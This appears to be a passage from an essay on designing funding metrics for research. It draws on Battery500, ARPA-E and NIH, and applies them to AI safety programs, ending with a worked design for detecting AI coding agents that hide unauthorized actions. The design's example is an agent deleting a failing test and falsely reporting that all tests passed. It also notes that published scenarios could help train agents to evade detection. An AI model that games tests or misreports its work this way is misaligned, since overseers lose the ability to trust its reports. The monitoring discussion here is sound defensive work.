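*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) ranks kinds of safety research by how easily people can judge the results. "Number-go-up" tasks, which aim to raise a measured score, are the easiest to judge. Ordinary experiments are harder, but people have a good record of judging them. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can do little more than think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith would have AI do a great deal of the checkable work first, then use that work to help automate the rest safely.

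*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) favors overseeing AI through learning and inquiry over fixed tests. They argue that the tests are not really external to the models, because the same competitive pressures shape both. They also write that models adapt to an evaluation while it is going on, without needing human intervention. That fairly describes a company that trains on its test results, but scoring a finished model doesn't retrain it.

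*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Researchers can't safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to work on proxies such as honesty. The paper also argues that human judgment is systematically flawed on some of the most important tasks, including dividing resources between research directions. If so, replacing scores with inquiry doesn't remove the problem.

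The two sides disagree less than they seem to. frmsaul accepts that people must still choose which metrics matter, and that it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. They mainly disagree about whether progress on scored problems will help with unscored ones or draw money and attention away from them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) aims to narrow the gap between the two kinds of problem. It presents three benchmarks for the kind of argument found in philosophy, where experiments offer little feedback.

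### Hidden tests wear out

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for teams to raise their scores by tuning their work to particular questions. This approach worked for years in DARPA's speech research. But a hidden test loses value even if nobody leaks a question, because teams learn a little about the test from every score they receive.

Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a model to the same 400 hidden questions, and every version has a true pass rate of 80 percent. The standard error of each score is

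√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

or 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 85 percent. The team has gained 5 points by luck. A funder can prevent most of this by allowing one submission a year, or by keeping a second test and using it once, on the winner.

New questions also limit the damage from leaks, but they make results hard to compare across years, since this year's questions may be easier. To allow a comparison, the funder can score last year's system on the new questions too. The Department of Energy did something similar when it recalculated old fuel-cell costs under new assumptions.

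Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if they miss the same problems as the public ones. A secret set of similar dilemmas would probably not have exposed the Claude models that Anthropic had trained on cases like its blackmail test. So some hidden tests should be of a different kind from anything the teams have practiced on. Some should also be run later, to check whether gains last. Anthropic did not check whether the gains in its August experiments would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a company would normally do before releasing a model.

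### Energy and cycle life in the same battery

In the two-task model, a team neglects the unmeasured task because only the measured one is rewarded. The obvious remedy is to measure both and require both to improve. Battery500, a Department of Energy program that began in 2017, did this for electric car batteries. *Battery500 Consortium*, a page from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which leads the program, lists the program's goals as 500 watt-hours of energy per kilogram and 1,000 charge cycles, at well under $100 per kilowatt-hour.

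The program's researchers wanted to replace the graphite in one electrode with lithium metal, which holds almost ten times as much charge. But cells with lithium metal typically lasted 10 cycles or fewer, according to the Department of Energy. If the program had set only an energy target, a battery that wore out after ten days of daily charging could have met it.

In the table, energy multiplied by cycles gives the most energy a kilogram of battery could deliver over its life. Real batteries deliver somewhat less because their capacity fades. The 2020 result comes from *Battery500 Consortium Hits 350 Wh/kg And 350 Cycles* (Ruffo, 2020), and the 2021 result comes from Department of Energy slides (2021).

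| Battery | Watt-hours per kilogram | Cycles | Lifetime kilowatt-hours per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the energy target only | 500 | 10 | 5 |
| Result in 2020 | 350 | 350 | 123 |
| Result in 2021 | 350 | 600 | 210 |
| Meets both targets | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The energy figure did not change between 2020 and 2021, so a program that counted only energy would have reported no progress, even though the battery could deliver about 70 percent more energy over its life.

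This doesn't prove that the pairing caused the improvement, since nobody ran a similar program with one target. Battery500 was also slow. Ruffo recalls that the original aim was to meet both targets in five years, but Department of Energy slides (2023) still listed them as objectives. By then the wording was "up to" 1,000 cycles, which is a bad target because a battery that lasts 10 cycles meets it.

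Both numbers also have to come from the same battery. Otherwise a program can report the energy of one battery and the life of another, much as the fuel-cell model combined the best components from different laboratories. Even then, two numbers cover only two qualities. In 2021 the program listed performance under harsh conditions as future work, so a battery that lasts 600 cycles in a laboratory may not last that long in a Minnesota winter.

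If a funder adds a second number, missing it also needs to have consequences, as in the capability checks by Chen and colleagues. Otherwise, managers may ignore it, as they did the Pentagon's reliability requirements.

### Money the metric can't reach

A funder can also set aside part of its budget for projects that don't have to improve the metric. This protects exploratory work and is simpler than trying to write a metric that rewards everything worthwhile.

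ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, runs programs with specific technical targets. Every three years it also invites proposals on anything within its mission. An ARPA-E official told ExecutiveGov that the open call helps it find "areas that we had no idea existed". But each call lasts about three to four months, so someone with a good idea may have to wait nearly three years. DARPA, with roughly ten times the budget, keeps its open calls running all the time.

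Reserves often fail because funders don't spend enough of them. In 2009 the National Science Foundation launched EAGER, a program for untested and potentially transformative ideas. Five years later it was giving out a fifth of what some senior officials thought it should, according to the Good Science Project. Permission to fund risky work is evidently not enough, so a reserve should have a spending minimum as well as a maximum. It also needs its own judges, because the people responsible for the main target will probably prefer projects that might help with that target.

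### Rival approaches that can fail separately

Supporting several approaches reduces the risk that a target will lock a program into one technology. How much it helps depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose a funder backs three approaches that each have a 30 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent.

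Now suppose all three depend on an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 60 percent chance of success, so each still has a 30 percent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 47 percent.

All the concept cars from the three carmakers in the 80-mpg partnership depended on diesel engines. Battery500 is somewhat better protected against the failure of a single technology because it supports two chemistries, one pairing lithium metal with metal oxides and the other pairing it with sulfur, though both need the lithium metal to last.

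ARPA-E looks for approaches that other funders have neglected. In 2010 it started a carbon capture program that included enzymes, sponges and cryogenics, which the rest of the Department of Energy wasn't considering. The department's fossil energy office later took on 3 of the 15 projects, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). This is modest evidence that funding neglected approaches can widen a larger agency's portfolio.

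Funding rival teams costs money, and splitting a small budget five ways may leave every team too weak to learn anything. If all five work toward the same flawed metric, competition makes them exploit it faster.

### Who does the measuring

A funder can guard against flattering reports by having an independent party measure the results. This works best when the tester also chooses the test conditions, as NIST did in its speech evaluations. The F-35's range calculation would have been more informative if people with no stake in the aircraft had chosen the altitude and airspeed.

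This is harder to arrange for AI because outside testers usually need a company's permission to examine its best models closely. The market for tests also creates conflicts of interest. AI companies already buy safety research tasks for their models to practice on, and frmsaul knows of two small firms that specialize in making them. A firm that sells these tasks to an AI company shouldn't also write the tests used to evaluate that company.

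The funder has a conflict of interest too, because it wants to announce success. The tester should therefore publish its results and not depend on the program's director for its next contract. Even honest testing can't fix a bad metric, such as miles per gallon.

### Managers who can drop a milestone

A milestone can become a poor guide once a team learns something new. The Army kept its C-130 requirement for years after the reason for it no longer applied. At ARPA-E, program directors, who are technical experts usually serving three years, can change or drop a project's milestones. They review each project every quarter and rate it green, yellow or red.

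At least 45 percent of the projects that the National Academies examined had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any kind of change is probably higher, because the records missed changes to a milestone's value or date. If a team fails a milestone, the director tries to find out why before deciding whether to revise it. If a team passes easily, the director may make later milestones harder.

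ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. By law, program directors must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, but no fixed number of red ratings triggers this. That flexibility seems sensible, because a project rated red had a 34 percent chance of a better rating in the next quarter. A rule that automatically ended projects after two red quarters would have stopped some that went on to recover.

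*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studied these decisions using the agency's internal data. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than others that ended up a similar size. This suggests that directors could recognize weak projects, although the cuts might also have reduced output by disrupting the work.

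On average, though, directors added half a year and $0.2 million to a project, on awards that averaged $2.3 million. They may have been rewarding success, or just found it hard to say no. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) found some support for the idea that they were rewarding success. Well-rated projects were likely to get more money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely to end.

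But the director who rates a project can also loosen its milestones, so a project may be rated green only because the director lowered the standard. The National Academies couldn't determine whether this had happened because ARPA-E had not systematically recorded why milestones changed. A funder that copies the system should keep a record of the original milestones and the reason for each change.

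A funder can also let project milestones change while keeping the mission fixed. ARPA-E did this in one program, where it held to a demanding target by requiring applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour for storing electricity. Companies later adopted that number as a benchmark.

Under Anthony Tether, DARPA made more use of milestones that ended a project if the team missed them. The share of its funding going to university researchers fell by half in the same period. Tether was also moving the agency toward military applications, so the milestones may not explain the drop.

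ARPA-E's record is still incomplete. By 2018 it had produced no success comparable to DARPA's role in the internet, and many of the people who have studied it worked on the same official assessment.

### The 2008 advice on ultimate outcomes

In 2002 the White House budget office introduced a rating system that asked agencies to show every year that their programs had become more efficient, preferably in terms of results. The Environmental Protection Agency struggled to do this for research and asked for advice. The National Academies' *Evaluating Research Efficiency in EPA*, published in 2008, concluded that "ultimate outcomes" such as lives saved or cleaner air are not a valid measure of research efficiency. These outcomes are usually unpredictable, may come long after the research ends, and depend on what other people do.

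Suppose scientists test a chemical and find no sign that it is toxic. Regulators then do nothing, so there is no ultimate outcome to count. The study was still useful because it prevented unnecessary rules.

The National Academies recommended using numbers only to measure how well an agency runs its research, such as the average cost of a laboratory analysis. They also proposed tracking "intermediate outcomes", such as a scientific assessment that is ready when regulators need it. They recommended panels of experts to judge whether an agency was funding the right research and doing it well.

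This advice conflicts with Thakur's proposal to judge health agencies by their effect on people's lives. The panel glut that helped SunShot supports the advice, but the advice was about annual efficiency ratings. An agency can still use an ultimate outcome to choose its work for the next ten years without rating itself on that outcome every year.

For AI safety, an intermediate outcome might be a detection method that an outside group has tested and a company uses before releasing a model. Experts would still have to judge whether the method was worth developing.

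### How good is expert judgment?

*TASTE*, an August 2026 study by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether safety researchers agree about which proposals are good. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four people judged each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

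Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. After discussion, agreement among the most confident judgments was 68 percent. Baig and colleagues also tried requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores and limiting how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

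The 77 percent describes cases chosen because a confident judge thought one proposal was clearly better, not ordinary funding decisions. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, which was 49 percent afterward across all levels of confidence, slightly lower than before. Discussing a proposal and then counting only the judgments people felt sure of seems to have helped.

Real panels probably do better than 53 percent. One model wrote all the proposals, and each comparison was between answers to the same question, so the differences may have been small. The researchers also had only about six minutes per proposal in the first round. One reader objected in a comment on *TASTE* that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues attributed 17 percent of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9 percent to someone not knowing about earlier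 work. More time would help with both, but less with the 23 percent they attributed to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave.

AI models did worse. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Some models changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. A funder that replaced its assessors with a model in August would have assessed proposals faster but lost most of the assessors' ability to judge them.

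In the earlier noise model, averaging the scores of four independent assessors instead of using one assessor's score raises the correlation with true value from 0.71 to 0.89. Averaging does not remove biases the assessors share. The National Academies cite a randomized study in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. But they also cite a study of NIH grants in which worse review scores were associated with fewer citations and patents, so the scores contained some information.

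ARPA-E gives its directors the reviews but doesn't require them to follow the ranking. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found that about half its projects had review scores too low for selection by rank alone. Directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer strongly supported them. On average, these projects did as well as the others on short-term measures. This is reassuring about the directors' judgment, but those measures can't show whether the risky choices will produce more breakthroughs.

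People can game assessments based on judgment as well as numerical scores. MATS, the safety training program, gave some 2026 applicants a test of research taste. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the results included a "Cheated" category for people flagged for misusing AI tools.

### A worked design

Suppose a foundation has $60 million for a three-year program to detect AI coding agents that hide what they have done. An agent might delete a failing test and report that all tests passed.

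The program's target is a detector that catches at least 90 percent of runs in which an agent hides an unauthorized action, while flagging no more than 1 percent of honest runs. Both numbers must come from the same detector at the same setting, so a detector can't meet the target by flagging every run.

| Use of the money | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Teams working toward the target | $36 million | At least three approaches, none with more than half |
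| Reserve | $12 million | Separate judges, no test scores required |
| Hidden tests and outside audits | $9 million | A group that neither the teams nor AI companies pay |
| Staff | $3 million | Enough to review every project quarterly |

Each year the testing group writes new scenarios and runs 1,000 dishonest and 5,000 honest examples. At least one of the AI models in the test is new to the teams. Each team submits one detector. The group then publishes that year's scenarios for practice.

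With only 200 honest runs, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 2 percent would still pass about 24 percent of the time, but with 5,000 it would almost never pass. With 1,000 dishonest runs, a measured catch rate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

The reserve funds research on questions the test can't measure, such as whether detectors will still work on much more capable models. The foundation must spend all $12 million on this research and can't move any of it to the main teams as the deadline approaches.

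Program managers may change or drop a team's milestones in any quarter if they record the original milestones and their reason. Only an outside panel can change the 90 percent or 1 percent figure, and it has to publish results under both the old and new definitions.

The foundation announces its stopping rule before the first grant. It declares success if a detector meets both numbers two years in a row and an outside team then tries for three months and fails to find an easy way around it. If the best detector gains less than 5 points on the same hidden test in two years, the foundation closes the main program. If the best detector scores more than 15 points lower on hidden cases than on published ones, the foundation stops rewarding scores until the testers find out why.

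Here is how the last condition might work. The table gives invented catch rates for detectors that stay within the limit on false alarms.

| Detector | Published cases | Hidden cases, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best from year 1 | 72% | 69% |
| Best from year 2 | 88% | 70% |

Detection improved by 16 points in a year on the published cases but by only 1 point on the hidden cases, a gain that could easily be chance. The year 2 detector's scores on the two sets differ by 18 points, so the foundation stops paying for higher scores. The testers might then discover that the detector had learned the phrases agents used in the published scenarios. The reserve's projects continue because their funding never depended on the score.

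The design is still vulnerable because the dishonest runs include only the kinds of concealment that somebody thought to stage, so a detector could pass and still miss others. Publishing old scenarios also helps anyone who wants to train an agent to evade detection. No study shows that a reserve should be 20 percent instead of 10, or that 15 points is the right gap, so the foundation should expect to revise both numbers in its next program.
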